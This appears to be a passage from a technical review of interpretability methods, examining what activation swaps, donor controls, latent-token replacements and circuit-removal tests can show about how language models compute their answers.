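The circuits initially looked specialised. In four of the five models, rarer words produced larger circuits. Circuits from the same band also shared slightly more connections than circuits from different bands. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared 38.5% of the connections found in either, compared with 36.6% for two circuits from different bands.

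The researchers then tested circuits on bands other than their own. In the largest model, average accuracy was 0.88 on a circuit's own band and 0.86 on the others. In a second test, they started with the connections shared by all five conditions and added those found in only one. If the added connections were specialised, they should have helped their own band most. In the largest model, they raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and 0.733 on the others, a ratio of 97%. An equal number of random connections raised it by only 0.010. The smallest model, which was poor at the task to begin with, had the lowest ratio, 81%.

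Bayat Makou and colleagues call this "phantom specialization" because the circuits differ in structure, but there is no reliable evidence of a matching difference in what they compute. They attribute this to redundancy. If several connections can do the same job, the procedure needs to keep only some of them, and small differences between inputs can determine which. In support of this, 87–93% of the connections unique to one condition appeared in only one of its three samples. Connections shared by at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover nearly all of a circuit's accuracy in every model but the smallest.

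Grouped by task, all these circuits are same-family donors, so the result is close to a tie within a family. The connections unique to a band still helped that band slightly more, by 0.016–0.029, and the difference was statistically significant in all five models. The researchers attribute it to their method of corrupting connections, because it disappeared when they replaced the activations with zeros. But in the three largest models, using zeros was so destructive that the extra connections raised accuracy by at most 0.004 on any band, so an advantage would have been very hard to detect. When they used average activations instead, the advantage was again not significant, but the ratio in the largest model fell to 66%. A small specialised component therefore remains possible.

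In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on common words, while circuits from common words scored 71.7% on rarer ones. Circuit size is a plausible explanation for this asymmetry, since the circuits for rare words contained more connections. On a second task, matching a verb to its subject, the circuits for rare words were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. Transfer between bands remained high on that task, with ratios of 0.94–0.99.

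Another of the study's tests is weaker evidence of a shared computation than it seems. The researchers swapped the hidden state at the final position between sequences, and the four larger models gave the donor's answer at least 94% of the time. Results for donors from the same band and from other bands differed by at most 0.004. But this comparison used the layer where the swap worked best, which was in the last quarter of every model. The state may already contain the answer by then, so the tie may show only that models store rare and common answers in the same form.

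Even a shared circuit doesn't process every input the same way. Predictions for rare words settled about 78–90% of the way through the layers, compared with 61–72% for common words.

### A control in which transfer should fail

High transfer would mean little if the method could not detect two separate computations. To check that it could, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of each prompt is a cue that selects the rule. Under one rule, the model must find an earlier occurrence of a query token and copy the token that followed it. Under the other, it must ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a fixed table memorised in training. Prompts that differ only in the cue can therefore have different correct answers.

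Seven models learned both rules. Before looking for circuits, the researchers tested whether the rules depended on different components. In six of the seven, disabling the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not the memorised answers. Disabling the MLPs, the other main components of a transformer layer, did the reverse.

They then applied the same procedure to those six models. Circuits from repeated samples of one rule transferred almost perfectly, and their overlap was 0.789, where 1 means identical. Between rules, the overlap fell to 0.211 and accuracy fell to 57.7%, where guessing between the two rules' answers would give about 50%. Connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, with a ratio of −5.6% compared with 81–97% for frequency bands.

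This control makes the tie between frequency bands much more informative, since the same method found a difference where one existed. But that difference was extreme, with one rule relying on attention and the other on MLPs. The control doesn't show that the method would detect two variants of one mechanism in a pretrained model, or the same connections serving different functions at different positions in the text. ACDC might miss the second case because it keeps or removes a connection for all positions at once.

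### Partial transfer between families

If a tie within a family reflects a shared computation, the next question is how far the sharing extends. Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, tested this with three families of structured problems: networks of relations, simple program memory, and chains of proof. (An API is an interface that many programs can use.) The model reads a description, and the researchers save its hidden state before revealing the task, such as comparing, verifying or updating something. They then compress the state into a short code and insert it into another run.

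They constructed three kinds of donor:

- **Same-family donors** matched the recipient in task family, difficulty, output length and the role of the transferred information. The insertion point and the norm of the code were also the same.
- **Cross-family donors** kept the insertion point and scale but came from a different family.
- **Matched-random donors** are harder to classify. The main text describes them as equally strong interventions without the right causal identity, and the supplement adds that they preserved the task family. They are therefore not random sources in the usual sense, and may be closer to same-family donors with the wrong role.

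The score averages three quantities: how often the donor's information had its intended effect, how much unrelated information survived, and how rarely irrelevant donor content came with it. Ma and colleagues compared one code shared by all operations with a separate code for each, a mixture of the two, and information distributed over many components.

| Type of code | Same-family | Cross-family | Matched-random |
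|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Separate for each operation | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| Mixture | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Distributed | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

The baseline for these scores is about 0.67, because an insertion that changed nothing would have no intended effect but would preserve all the unrelated information and import nothing, scoring (0 + 1 + 1)/3. For the shared code, matched-random donors scored below this baseline, while cross-family donors scored 0.11 above it and same-family donors 0.21 above it. Even with perfect scores on the other two quantities, a cross-family score of 0.78 requires the intended effect in about a third of cases, so some information did transfer between families. Ma and colleagues mention overlapping structure, general compatibility of the layer and shared low-level features as possible reasons, and they don't claim a universal interface.

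For the distributed code, the three quantities are 0.48, 0.52 and 0.42, which average 0.47, but the paper lists the composite as 0.46. The paper attributes such differences to rounding, but rounding can't explain this one because the unrounded quantities must average at least 0.468. The error of 0.01 doesn't affect the comparison between donors.

How the researchers decided that the code was shared matters more. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, shared and separate codes preserved the model's later responses almost equally well, with average distortions of 0.341 and 0.343. The researchers chose the shared code because it gave a shorter description of the data. In a blind test on 16 small models with known designs, their method identified 14 correctly. Both errors were among the four models with separate codes, and the method labelled one of those as shared, which is the mistake that anyone holding this view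 needs to avoid.

### Whether exchangeable states share only an answer format

Same-family donors may be interchangeable simply because they all carry the same information about the type of answer. For example, a state from any prompt about capitals might carry only the information that the answer should be a city, and the model might then pick the city it associates most strongly with the country.

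Todd and colleagues provide some support for this objection. When they converted function vectors into words, many produced words of the right type, such as plural nouns for the plural task and cities for the capitals task. They then built new vectors that matched only the 100 most likely words. For capitals, the new vector reached 58.1% accuracy, compared with 83.2% for the original, so much of the effect may come from the type of answer. For antonyms, the new vector reached only 4.8%, compared with 48.2% for the original.

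A better test uses two tasks with the same answer format. Hendel and colleagues gave models examples of one task and inserted the task vector of another. When the examples were for choosing the last item in a list and the vector was for choosing the first, the model chose the first item 78% of the time. Both answers come from the same list, so a signal about format could not explain this choice. The result for verbs was higher, at 95%, but is weaker evidence because the past tense and the "-ing" form look different.

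Natural text gives a similar result. GPT-J almost never completed "The word x can be understood as a synonym for" with an antonym, but with the antonym vector added it did so 52.7% of the time, even though the sentence called for a synonym. Synonyms and antonyms are the same kind of word.

Todd and colleagues also took the vector for giving the capital of the first country in a list, added the one for copying the last item, and subtracted the one for copying the first. The resulting vector made GPT-J give the capital of the last country in 60% of cases, compared with 32% when it had ten examples instead. This suggests that the vectors contain separate information about which item to select and what to do with it. The same arithmetic worked in only 7% of cases for antonyms, so not every task can be separated this well.

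### What the view needs beyond a tie

An experiment on capitals can combine these tests. Suppose the recipient is "Australia →" and the state from a prompt about other capitals makes the model answer "Canberra", as the matched state does. If removing the state leaves the model unable to answer, the tie can't be due to an unused component. The experimenter then needs a donor from prompts that map countries to their largest cities. This donor should change the answer to "Sydney" if the state carries the task, but make no difference if the state carries only "the answer is a city".

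That change would be good evidence that the model represents the task in a form that applies to many countries, but it would not show whether the model looks up their capitals in the same way. To test that, the experimenter would have to exchange the later components that do the lookup. The experimenter would also need a case like the two-rule transformers, in which the lookups are known to differ and the exchange fails.

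## The view that a tie with same-family donors shows no input-specific work

Suppose a model produces six hidden vectors before it answers a maths question, and it answers just as well when those vectors are replaced with ones from a different maths question. Research on task vectors would suggest that both sets carry a shared computation. The deflationary interpretation is only that the model doesn't use the vectors to work out the answer to this particular question, though they may have some other function. Vectors used to work out an answer have to differ between questions with different answers, so replacing them with another question's vectors should spoil the calculation.

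This argument is strongest in research on latent reasoning, where developers say that latent tokens replace written reasoning steps. A tie with another question's tokens contradicts that claim.

### How latent tokens are produced and swapped

A language model normally converts its final hidden state at each position into a word, which becomes its next input. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) studies two methods, Coconut and CODI, that skip this conversion. After a marker opens the latent stretch, the model's final hidden state becomes its next input directly. This repeats a fixed number of times, six in the paper's experiments, and then a closing marker returns the model to ordinary text for the answer. CODI also passes each hidden state through a small extra network before feeding it back in.

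Both methods learn from written solutions. A Coconut model starts by writing out its steps, and training gradually replaces the steps with latent tokens. CODI trains on written and latent reasoning together, and pulls one internal state of the latent version towards its counterpart in the written version. We might therefore expect the latent tokens to hold the steps, and sometimes they seem to. For example, one question concerns a person who solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. Dilgren and Wiegreffe converted a Coconut model's latent vectors into their closest words and found 30, 40 and 70 at three of the positions, in the order of the calculation.

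A latent swap replaces the recipient's whole latent sequence with a donor's but leaves the recipient's question in place. The model can still read that question while answering, which is the main weakness of the argument that a tie shows no input-specific work.

### Swapping latent and written reasoning

In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared written and latent reasoning in the same experiment. They fine-tuned four open models on ProntoQA, a set of logic puzzles, and tested them on MMLU, which has multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. The models reasoned either in writing or in five latent tokens made by the Coconut method. The researchers then swapped the reasoning between randomly chosen questions.

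| Model | Written: accuracy before → after | Written: answers changed | Latent: accuracy before → after | Latent: answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 62.8% → 43.4% | 52.8% | 60.9% → 61.0% | 17.9% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 75.2% → 25.3% | 73.1% | 39.7% → 40.6% | 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2% → 37.3% | 62.3% | 71.3% → 69.9% | 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% → 23.7% | 74.9% | 74.4% → 71.0% | 23.1% |

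Replacing the models' written reasoning with another question's lowered their scores by between 19 and 50 percentage points, while replacing their latent tokens with another question's lowered them by at most 3.4. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the latent tokens are placeholders and that the base model probably does the reasoning without them. Because the donors came from the whole exam, many must have belonged to a different subject, so the near-tie is more striking than it would be if the donors had all been similar questions.

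However, written reasoning is a demanding comparison because it often includes its conclusion. A model that only copied the donor's answer letter would be right about a quarter of the time, close to what Falcon and LLaMA 2 scored after the swap. The result for written reasoning therefore shows that the models follow the text they are given, but not necessarily that they follow its steps.

The last column is harder to reconcile with the view that latent tokens are placeholders. If a model ignored its latent tokens and always chose its most likely answer, swapping them would not change any answers, but it changed 8–23% of them. Accuracy stayed about the same because nearly as many answers became right as became wrong. Unless repeat runs change answers equally often, the latent tokens influence these models.

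If accuracy stays the same when a same-family donor's latent tokens replace the original ones, there are at least three possible explanations. The model may ignore the latent tokens. It may need them only as a generic signal, for example to start its final answer immediately, in which case any typical sequence will do. Or the tokens may hold information about the question that the model can also get by rereading the question. In that third case, the tokens do input-specific work despite the tie. Other measurements could help distinguish these explanations.

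| Account | Removing the latent tokens | Individual outputs after a swap | Donor's answer after a swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model ignores them | No effect | Unchanged | No more common than without a swap |
| They are a generic signal | Performance or format changes | Mostly unchanged | No more common than without a swap |
| They repeat information available elsewhere | Little effect while the other route is open | May change | May become more common, above all when the other route is blocked |

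### Removing the latent tokens

Dilgren and Wiegreffe removed latent tokens by inserting the closing marker early. They tested small models based on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2-1B on three datasets. Two, PrOntoQA and ProsQA, ask whether something belongs to a category, given a list of invented facts such as "every kerpus is a yumpus". On both, the models almost always gave their usual answer with no latent tokens. On the third, GSM8k-Aug, which contains grade-school arithmetic problems, the models needed on average 23–69% of their latent tokens before the answer settled.

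The researchers also replaced each latent token with the average token at that position, computed over a separate set of questions from the same dataset. This average works like a same-family donor with the details of individual questions averaged out.

| Model | Normal arithmetic accuracy | Change on arithmetic | Change on PrOntoQA | Change on ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 33.1% | −26.0 points | 0.0 | 0.0 |
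| CODI, GPT-2 | 42.2% | −31.5 points | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Coconut, Llama 3.2-1B | 35.7% | −5.8 points | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CODI, Llama 3.2-1B | 56.0% | −25.0 points | −0.1 | 0.0 |

On the logic puzzles, the tie and the removal test both indicate that the models don't use the tokens. On arithmetic, the same methods produced tokens whose question-specific content matters a great deal. With averaged vectors, both Llama models fell to about 30%, the score of a Llama model trained to answer immediately, so averaging seems to have removed almost all the benefit of latent reasoning for them. The GPT-2 models fell to 7% and 11%, below the 17% of a GPT-2 model trained to answer immediately, so the averaged vectors probably also did some harm of their own.

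Other evidence from the arithmetic problems fits this. In 65–93% of the problems that a model answered correctly, Dilgren and Wiegreffe found a complete correct solution in the words closest to its latent tokens, if they also allowed numbers from the question. When they searched for solutions to five other problems of the same length, they found one in only 2–8% of cases. They note that finding a solution in the vectors doesn't prove that the model uses it, but the losses from averaging suggest that the models use at least some of this content.

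Latent tokens could come with better scores even if the model doesn't use them, because its training may also differ. GPT-2 scored 76% on ProsQA when trained to answer immediately and 98% with Coconut, but only the Coconut model also learned from written solutions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore trained a single model to answer immediately, after written steps, or after latent tokens. It scored 94.2% on ProsQA both with latent tokens and without any reasoning, so the earlier gain very likely came from the training.

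This complicates the MMLU result, because Zhang and colleagues trained their models on the same kind of puzzle. If the larger models, like the small ones, had little need for latent tokens on those puzzles, they may never have learned to rely on them. The near-tie on MMLU could then result from the training data rather than reflect a general fact about latent reasoning.

### Latent tokens as a signal about format

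The best evidence for a generic signal comes from LatentChem, the chemistry model in *Reasoning or Just Prompting?*, which produces ten latent tokens before it answers. Removing these tokens cut its text-overlap score for describing molecules by more than half, from 0.1558 to 0.0610, so the model does use them. But replacing them with another molecule's tokens hardly changed the score.

The outputs suggest that the model uses its latent tokens at least partly to set the format of its response. With the tokens, it nearly always went straight to a final answer, which averaged 123 words. Without them, it wrote a median of five numbered steps and then a final answer of only 17 words, so the total length hardly changed. Since the score counts only the final answer, it falls when the chemistry moves into the steps, even if every claim stays the same. An automated judge that read the complete responses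 found no clear difference in chemical correctness. Removing the tokens but asking in words for a descriptive paragraph recovered 57% of the lost score.

A single sequence of vectors, averaged over 40 other molecules and used for every input, kept 97–102% of the normal score on descriptions and on six molecule-improvement tasks. The model still needs vectors with roughly the right values, since ten vectors of zeros scored 0.0815 on descriptions, while an averaged sequence scored 0.1564. The paper compares the vectors to a soft prompt, a fixed set of learned vectors placed before the answer to steer a model. Shortening the sequence had the same effect whether the vectors were shared or computed for the molecule. In both cases, the model wrote out steps every time with two positions and never with six.

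The tie is weaker evidence because the swaps were small. About 96% of the variation in LatentChem's description vectors follows the same path from step to step for every molecule. A typical swap therefore moved the vectors less than the mildest random noise the researchers tested, and noise several times larger barely changed the score. The researchers also trained models whose latent tokens differed more between molecules. Swaps did no harm there either, but removing the tokens from those models made almost no difference. The study therefore tested larger swaps only in models that hardly use their latent tokens, not in the one that relies on them.

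Near-identical vectors still count against the claim that each molecule gets its own chain of reasoning, but they don't disprove it, because the small differences carry some chemical information. A linear probe on the vectors could predict the number of rings in a molecule much better than the molecule's size could.

Some models depend on the markers around the latent tokens rather than on the tokens themselves. In *Beyond Visual Memory*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about images, with latent tokens between two learned markers. They tested two training stages of each of three methods, MVH, ILVR and Monet. For each model, they collected the questions it solved with latent tokens but missed without them, then kept the markers and removed everything between them. The MVH and ILVR models still solved an average of 92–100% of these questions. In three of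 those four models, setting the markers to zero lowered accuracy by 38–65 points, whereas replacing the contents between the markers lowered it by about one point. An experiment that swapped only the contents would therefore have missed these models' dependence on the markers.

The Monet models behaved differently, although they were about as accurate. Zeroing their markers lowered accuracy by at most 2 points, and replacing the contents lowered it slightly more.

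### Movement towards the donor

When LatentChem received another molecule's latent tokens, 87–93% of its answers on the molecule-improvement tasks stayed exactly the same, but only 16.5% of its descriptions did. The latent tokens therefore have some effect on the descriptions, but this is weak evidence that they carry input-specific content, because one different word early in a description can alter everything after it.

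If the swapped tokens carried facts about the donor molecule, the changed outputs should resemble the donor more. The researchers found no consistent shift on any of the seven tasks. In 600 swaps on the improvement tasks, the model never returned the donor's structure or the answer it had given for the donor. The researchers acknowledge that this can't distinguish information the model ignores from information it also gets from the input.

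Guo and colleagues chose their donors to make such movement easier to interpret. Their questions were multiple-choice, and they used five sources for the states at the latent positions:

| Source | Image | Correct answer letter |
|---|---|---|
| Self | The recipient's own | Same |
| Label-matched | Different | Same |
| Label-mismatched | Different | Different |
| Same-image | Same, with a different question | Varies |
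| Random | Another example | Varies |

If the states carried only an answer letter, a label-matched donor would do no harm and a label-mismatched one would pull the model towards the wrong letter. A same-image donor preserves the scene but not the part the question asks about. Self-swaps changed accuracy by at most 0.018, or one of the 57 questions used for this check.

Across four benchmarks, the models gave the donor's answer in 5.3–12.7% of cases. The paper compares this with a 25% chance rate and reports that every confidence interval lies below it. But 25% is the wrong baseline because the models aren't guessing. They still have the right image and question, and they normally answer 67–70% of the questions correctly. If their errors fall evenly on the three wrong letters, they would give a mismatched donor's letter in 10–11% of cases without any swap. The measured rates are close to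 or below that, so the paper is probably right to conclude that little transfers. However, the comparison with 25% can't establish this, since a rise from 11% to 20% would also have been below chance. A better baseline is how often the model gives the donor's letter on the same pairs when nothing is swapped.

The swaps also varied in how much they could affect. Guo and colleagues replaced the states at layers 5, 14 and 27, one layer at a time. The underlying model has 28 layers, and later tokens attend to the latent positions through keys and values in each. A swap at layer 27 leaves nearly all of those keys and values unchanged, so a null result there is almost guaranteed, and the swaps at layer 5 are a much better test.

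### Blocking the other route

The easiest way to test whether latent tokens merely repeat information from the input is to remove the input. Guo and colleagues replaced the image with a blank one, and the accuracy of one MVH model fell from 84.5% to 22.8%. They then inserted the latent states that the model had produced from the original image. Accuracy rose to 27.6%, recovering 7.8% of the loss. With only 58 examples, the 95% interval for the recovered share runs from −15% to 29%, so the states cannot replace the image but may contain some of the information required to answer correctly.

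In LatentChem, molecule-specific work could have reached the answer by a second route. While the model generates latent tokens, it uses them to update a separate representation of the molecule, and the swap left the recipient's updated version in place. To check this route, the researchers combined the representation from before any updates with the shared latent sequence. On 160 molecules this scored 0.1530, compared with 0.1482 when they combined the same representation with each molecule's own latent tokens. The updates therefore can't explain the tie on descriptions, although the model still had the molecule itself in its input.

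The swap has a very different result in some systems where the original input is gone by the time the model needs it. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, trained small transformers to play games with a limited memory. The agent has direct access to at most its last 32 steps. Everything older has to fit into a summary of four vectors, which the agent rewrites whenever the 32-step window fills up.

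In one game, the agent sees 104 cards from four categories, one at a time, and at each step must state how many cards of a given category have appeared. Wang and colleagues replaced the agent's summary with one from another run of the same game (a same-family donor). The agent then answered with the counts implied by the donor's summary until the next rewrite. For example, if nine cards of a category had appeared in its own game and fourteen in the donor's, it would continue from fourteen. In another game, the agent has to find a hidden key, and after a swap it was far more likely to go first to where the donor's key had been.

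These agents had no other source for the early cards, and their training rewarded them for storing the counts. They answered 98.9% of the card questions correctly with the summary, while agents trained without one answered 68.0% correctly. When the researchers kept clearing the summary of an agent that had learned to use it, its accuracy fell below 68.0%. The contrast with LatentChem suggests that a tie may depend as much on whether the model can still read its input as on what the swapped vectors contain.

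### Language models that follow their latent tokens

Some language models follow their latent tokens even when the question is in their context. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, added a few tokens to the start of maths questions to mislead the model without changing the correct answer. They saved the latent tokens from these altered questions and inserted them into runs on the original questions, and then did the reverse. The donor and recipient are the same problem, so this is a same-instance swap, but with deliberately spoiled reasoning.

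| Model | Original question, own latents | Original question, spoiled latents | Altered question, own latents | Altered question, latents from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODI | 56.0% | 33.0% | 2.7% | 25.7% |
| SIM-CoT | 42.7% | 10.7% | 0.7% | 23.7% |
| PCCoT | 48.3% | 25.0% | 0.3% | 30.3% |
| CoLaR | 27.3% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 25.3% |
| RoT | 24.3% | 23.7% | 0.7% | 1.0% |

CoLaR's accuracy depends almost entirely on which latent tokens it receives, while RoT's depends almost entirely on which question it reads. The two models had similar accuracy to begin with, so ordinary test scores would not have shown this difference. In the other three models, accuracy depends on both the question and the latent tokens.

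Disruption probably doesn't fully explain the loss from spoiled latents. As the last column shows, latents from the original question restored most of CoLaR's accuracy, so they must contain something useful. This experiment doesn't show what another question's latents would do, but it shows that swapping in similar vectors can still do harm. CoLaR's spoiled latents were more similar to its normal ones (cosine similarity 0.89) than latents from different questions were to each other (0.64), yet they eliminated nearly every correct answer.

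Chen and colleagues found that models that reason about images depend much less on their latent tokens. One of them scored 72% on a visual search benchmark whether it had its own latent tokens, corrupted ones or zeros.

Training can leave a model with latent tokens that barely depend on the input. *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* describes experiments in which edits to images, such as altering the colour of a mug, changed the correct answer in 81–86% of pairs. A standard latent reasoning model changed its answer in only 6–13%, and its latent tokens hardly changed, with an average cosine distance below 0.0005. Swapping latent tokens between two such images would be almost the same as a self-swap, so a tie would be close to inevitable.

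The researchers then trained a model with an extra objective that pulls the latent tokens towards the relevant part of the image and away from unrelated images. The same edits moved this model's tokens by 0.13–0.34. When the researchers replaced the latent tokens that the answer attended to most, the probability of the correct answer fell by 11 percentage points, from 0.70 to 0.59, compared with 4 points in the standard model. So the weak dependence in earlier visual models came at least partly from how their developers had trained them.

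### Work that a latent swap leaves in place

A latent swap usually replaces the vectors that enter the latent positions, but the model still does further computation at those positions. Even if the inputs were identical for every question, like a row of full stops, those positions could still attend to the question in each layer. Their hidden states, keys and values can then differ between questions, and the answer tokens can attend to them. Filler tokens may therefore give a model extra computation to use on the question, even though they have no content of their own.

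The same applies to a donor's latent tokens and to LatentChem's shared sequence. *Reasoning or Just Prompting?* notes of its own results that a fixed sequence is compatible with molecule-specific computation inside the model. A tie is evidence that the model didn't need the vectors it had produced for this input, but it may still do input-specific computation at the positions where those vectors go.

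Guo and colleagues found signs that the latent positions themselves can help. When they replaced an MVH model's learned markers with unfamiliar tokens and left nothing between them, accuracy fell sharply. Adding latent positions between the unfamiliar markers recovered much of the loss. They attribute the recovery to the extra capacity the positions provide, so they avoid calling the latent tokens useless. But the recovery doesn't show what the model computes at those positions, and a more familiar layout might have helped by itself.

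A direct test of this would be to swap the keys and values at the latent positions in every layer, as Darade and Thorat did for a single token in their arithmetic models. If swapping in a donor's input vectors doesn't hurt performance but swapping in its keys and values moves the answer towards the donor's, the model is doing question-specific work at those positions after it receives the vectors.

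## The view that donor scores alone do not identify a specialised computation

Suppose a donor's state changes a model's answer to the donor's answer. That state might have contained the finished answer, an instruction for computing it, or one fact that the rest of the model combined with others. The donor scores the same in all three cases. The most sceptical view of donor controls therefore holds that even a clean pattern of scores shows only which information affects the output, not which computation uses it or where in the model that computation happens.

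### Moving addition into a subtraction problem

Quirke examined attention heads that seemed to select which operation a model performs. The study used three chat models with 7–8 billion parameters and five families of short problems: arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times. The most instructive case is Qwen2.5-7B when asked for the time a few hours before or after a given time.

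Three common tests suggested that a few heads had a specific role in these questions. When Quirke set the output of five selected heads to zero, the log-probability of the correct answer fell by 1.875, so the probability fell by a factor of about 6.5. The log-probability fell by at most 0.486, a factor of 1.6, in any other family. A simple probe identified a prompt's family from the outputs of Qwen's selected heads with 77–91% accuracy. Quirke also zeroed the leading head, then restored its normal output at some tokens. Restoring it in the question reversed 82% of the damage, compared with 6% in the answer. The head therefore contributed while the model was processing the question, which is when a model would have to select the operation.

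If the head's output contains the operation, inserting that output into another problem should transfer the operation. Quirke inserted the output from a time-addition prompt into a time-subtraction prompt with the same template, answer options and format. The log-probability of the donor's answer rose by 1.209, which means its probability rose by a factor of about 3.4. By itself, this result looks like a transfer of addition.

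As a control, Quirke used donors with the same operation as the recipient but a different surface form. These donors can't switch the operation, so any rise in the donor's answer must come from something else in the donor's prompt. The rise was 1.338, a factor of about 3.8.

The 1.209 is therefore not evidence that addition was transferred. If addition had contributed anything beyond the general effect of inserting another prompt's state, the addition donor should have produced the larger rise, but its rise was smaller by 0.129. Impossible answers and answers in the wrong format also became more likely. Quirke concludes that the head's output carries broad context from the donor's prompt.

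The head may still carry some information about the operation. The two kinds of donor differ in other ways, each family had only 25 problems, and the paper reports these scores as point estimates. A slightly stronger context effect in the control could therefore hide a weak operation signal. But an experimenter who had used only the addition donor and a random vector would probably have reported a successful transfer. Both kinds of donor are time problems, so the experimenter could not have told from the label "same-family" that the second kind was necessary.

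Other heads gave simpler negative results. For four heads in Llama and Mistral, restoring the normal output in the question repaired 95–104% of the damage, but moving that output to a prompt with the opposite computation changed the log-probability of the donor's answer by between −0.21 and +0.001. The fully controlled test covered about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and family, and no head passed it.

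### What the positive controls cover

These failures mean little unless the method can detect a transferable state where one exists, so Quirke ran two positive controls. The first gave Qwen a function vector for a comparison task. When the prompt didn't specify the task, the vector raised the success rate from 26.7% to 80%. When the prompt explicitly instructed the model to do the opposite, the success rate stayed at zero. The experiments on heads also required the inserted state to override an explicit instruction, so the 80% result doesn't show that the method would work in those experiments.

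The other control used three tiny transformers that Quirke trained to add or subtract, depending on a cue, and give the last digit of the result. All three learned the task perfectly, but only one stored the operation compactly at the cue. In that model, inserting the average difference between the addition and subtraction states raised the rate of overridden answers from 4% to 94%, compared with 33% for the most effective random vector of the same size. The other two models had no strong compact state to find, so they were no use for testing the method's sensitivity.

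The method can detect an operation that overrides the prompt, but the demonstration used a hidden state in one toy model, not an attention head in a real one, so Quirke doesn't claim that the tested heads lack such a state. Hendel and colleagues' task vectors show that states in real models can override the examples in a prompt, but those experiments replaced a complete hidden state, and a single head contributes only part of one. Quirke's results are strong evidence that a head can be necessary, readable and restorable without being transferable, but much weaker evidence that transferable operations are rare.

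### One swapped message, three possible answers

Quirke's controls separate an operation from its context. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) describes a swap that distinguishes several computations at once, because each would produce a different answer. The networks consist of modules that communicate through a shared channel, called a workspace after a theory of consciousness in which information becomes conscious when many specialised processes can use it. The aim was to determine whether a module that receives a message computes something with it or merely passes it on.

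The main model has 6.9 million parameters and reads short descriptions of who holds which object and where each person is. The object module can read only the facts about objects, and the location module can read only the facts about places. To answer "Where is the football?", the location module needs information from the object module.

In the recipient input, Jeff has the football in the room, and Bill is at the hospital. In the donor input, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. In their experiment, He and Wu run the model on the recipient input but replace the object module's message with its message from the donor run.

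| What the location module does with the message | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | Room |
| Relays the donor's answer | Kitchen |
| Combines it with its own facts | Hospital |

"Hospital" is not the correct answer to either input, so the model should produce it only by taking Bill from the donor and looking up Bill's location in the recipient. The swap in the three-number addition network had the same structure.

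An ordinary donor would not distinguish relaying from recombining. If Bill were in the hospital in both inputs, both computations would produce "hospital". Counting correct answers would not distinguish them either, because "kitchen" and "hospital" are both wrong for the recipient.

He and Wu calibrated the test on four small networks whose computation was fixed by design. In the two relaying networks, the output depended only on the message, so the sender had to work out the location. In the two recombining networks, the sender passed on information about the person and the receiver looked up the location. All four networks answered every test question correctly and did much worse without the channel. After the swap, the relaying networks always gave the donor's answer and the recombining networks always gave the hybrid answer, so the test was right in all 4,096 cases.

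A more realistic comparison used two models that differed only in their training data. The sending module in each could read all the facts. For one model, He and Wu randomised the receiving module's answer records during training, so that only the sender could work out the answer. On 512 new questions, an ordinary donor moved both models to the donor's answer every time. With donors that allowed three distinct answers, one model relayed in all 512 cases and the other recombined in all 512. The ordinary donor score, 100% for both models, therefore did not distinguish between two opposite ways of dividing the computation between sender and receiver.

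In the four main models, the swap produced the hybrid answer in 97.2% of 2,048 cases, compared with 0.4% without it. The models gave the donor's answer in 1.0% of cases and the recipient's in 0.7%. He and Wu then tested how the message had this effect. The location module retrieves facts with queries, vectors that determine which records it reads. When they restored its original queries but left the donor's message in place, the original output returned in 2,047 cases. When they kept the original message and installed only the changed queries, the output matched that of the full swap, again in 2,047 cases. The message therefore works by redirecting the lookup from Jeff's record to Bill's.

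This is much closer to identifying a computation than a donor score is, but the researchers had to know the candidate computations in advance and find inputs for which those computations give different answers. The result was also less clear in an ordinary language model. Qwen2.5-1.5B first named the owner of an object and then looked up that person's locker code in a table. Swapping the model's state at the name raised the number of hybrid answers from 12 to 71 out of 128.

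### When removal misses a channel in use

He and Wu also trained two models with a second connection between the modules. In half of the training examples, they set the workspace to zero so that the models had to rely on the second connection alone.

The models used the workspace's content, although they could answer most of the same questions correctly without it. They normally answered 364 and 363 of 512 questions correctly, and zeroing the workspace made only 22 and 6 of those answers wrong. Swapping one message changed 76 and 134 outputs to the hybrid answer, compared with 3 and 2 for noise of the same size.

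The damage also depended on what replaced the workspace's contents. When He and Wu filled the workspace with messages from another input, the models lost 96 and 84 correct answers, probably because they had learned in training to handle a workspace full of zeros but not a plausible message from the wrong input. An experimenter who had tried only zeros might have concluded that the models weren't using the workspace, and would then have misread any donor result from it.

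### Removing a task's own circuit or another's

Researchers usually test a circuit, which can contain hundreds of components, by removing it and measuring the loss of accuracy. If removing random components reduces accuracy less, they often conclude that the circuit is how the model performs the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) adds a comparison with the circuits for other tasks.

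The researchers studied five models and six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, an automated method ranked the model's components by importance, and they kept the top 10%. The task's circuit consisted of the components kept in at least half of the examples. They removed a circuit by setting its components to zero.

Their main measure is the specificity gap, which is the accuracy a task loses when they remove its own circuit, minus the average loss when they remove another task's circuit. They calculated it with two ranking methods, EAP-IG and RelP. They also measured consistency, the share of a typical example's circuit that belongs to the circuit for the whole task.

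| Unit | Specificity gap, EAP-IG | Specificity gap, RelP | Consistency, EAP-IG | Consistency, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 88.6% | 78.4% |
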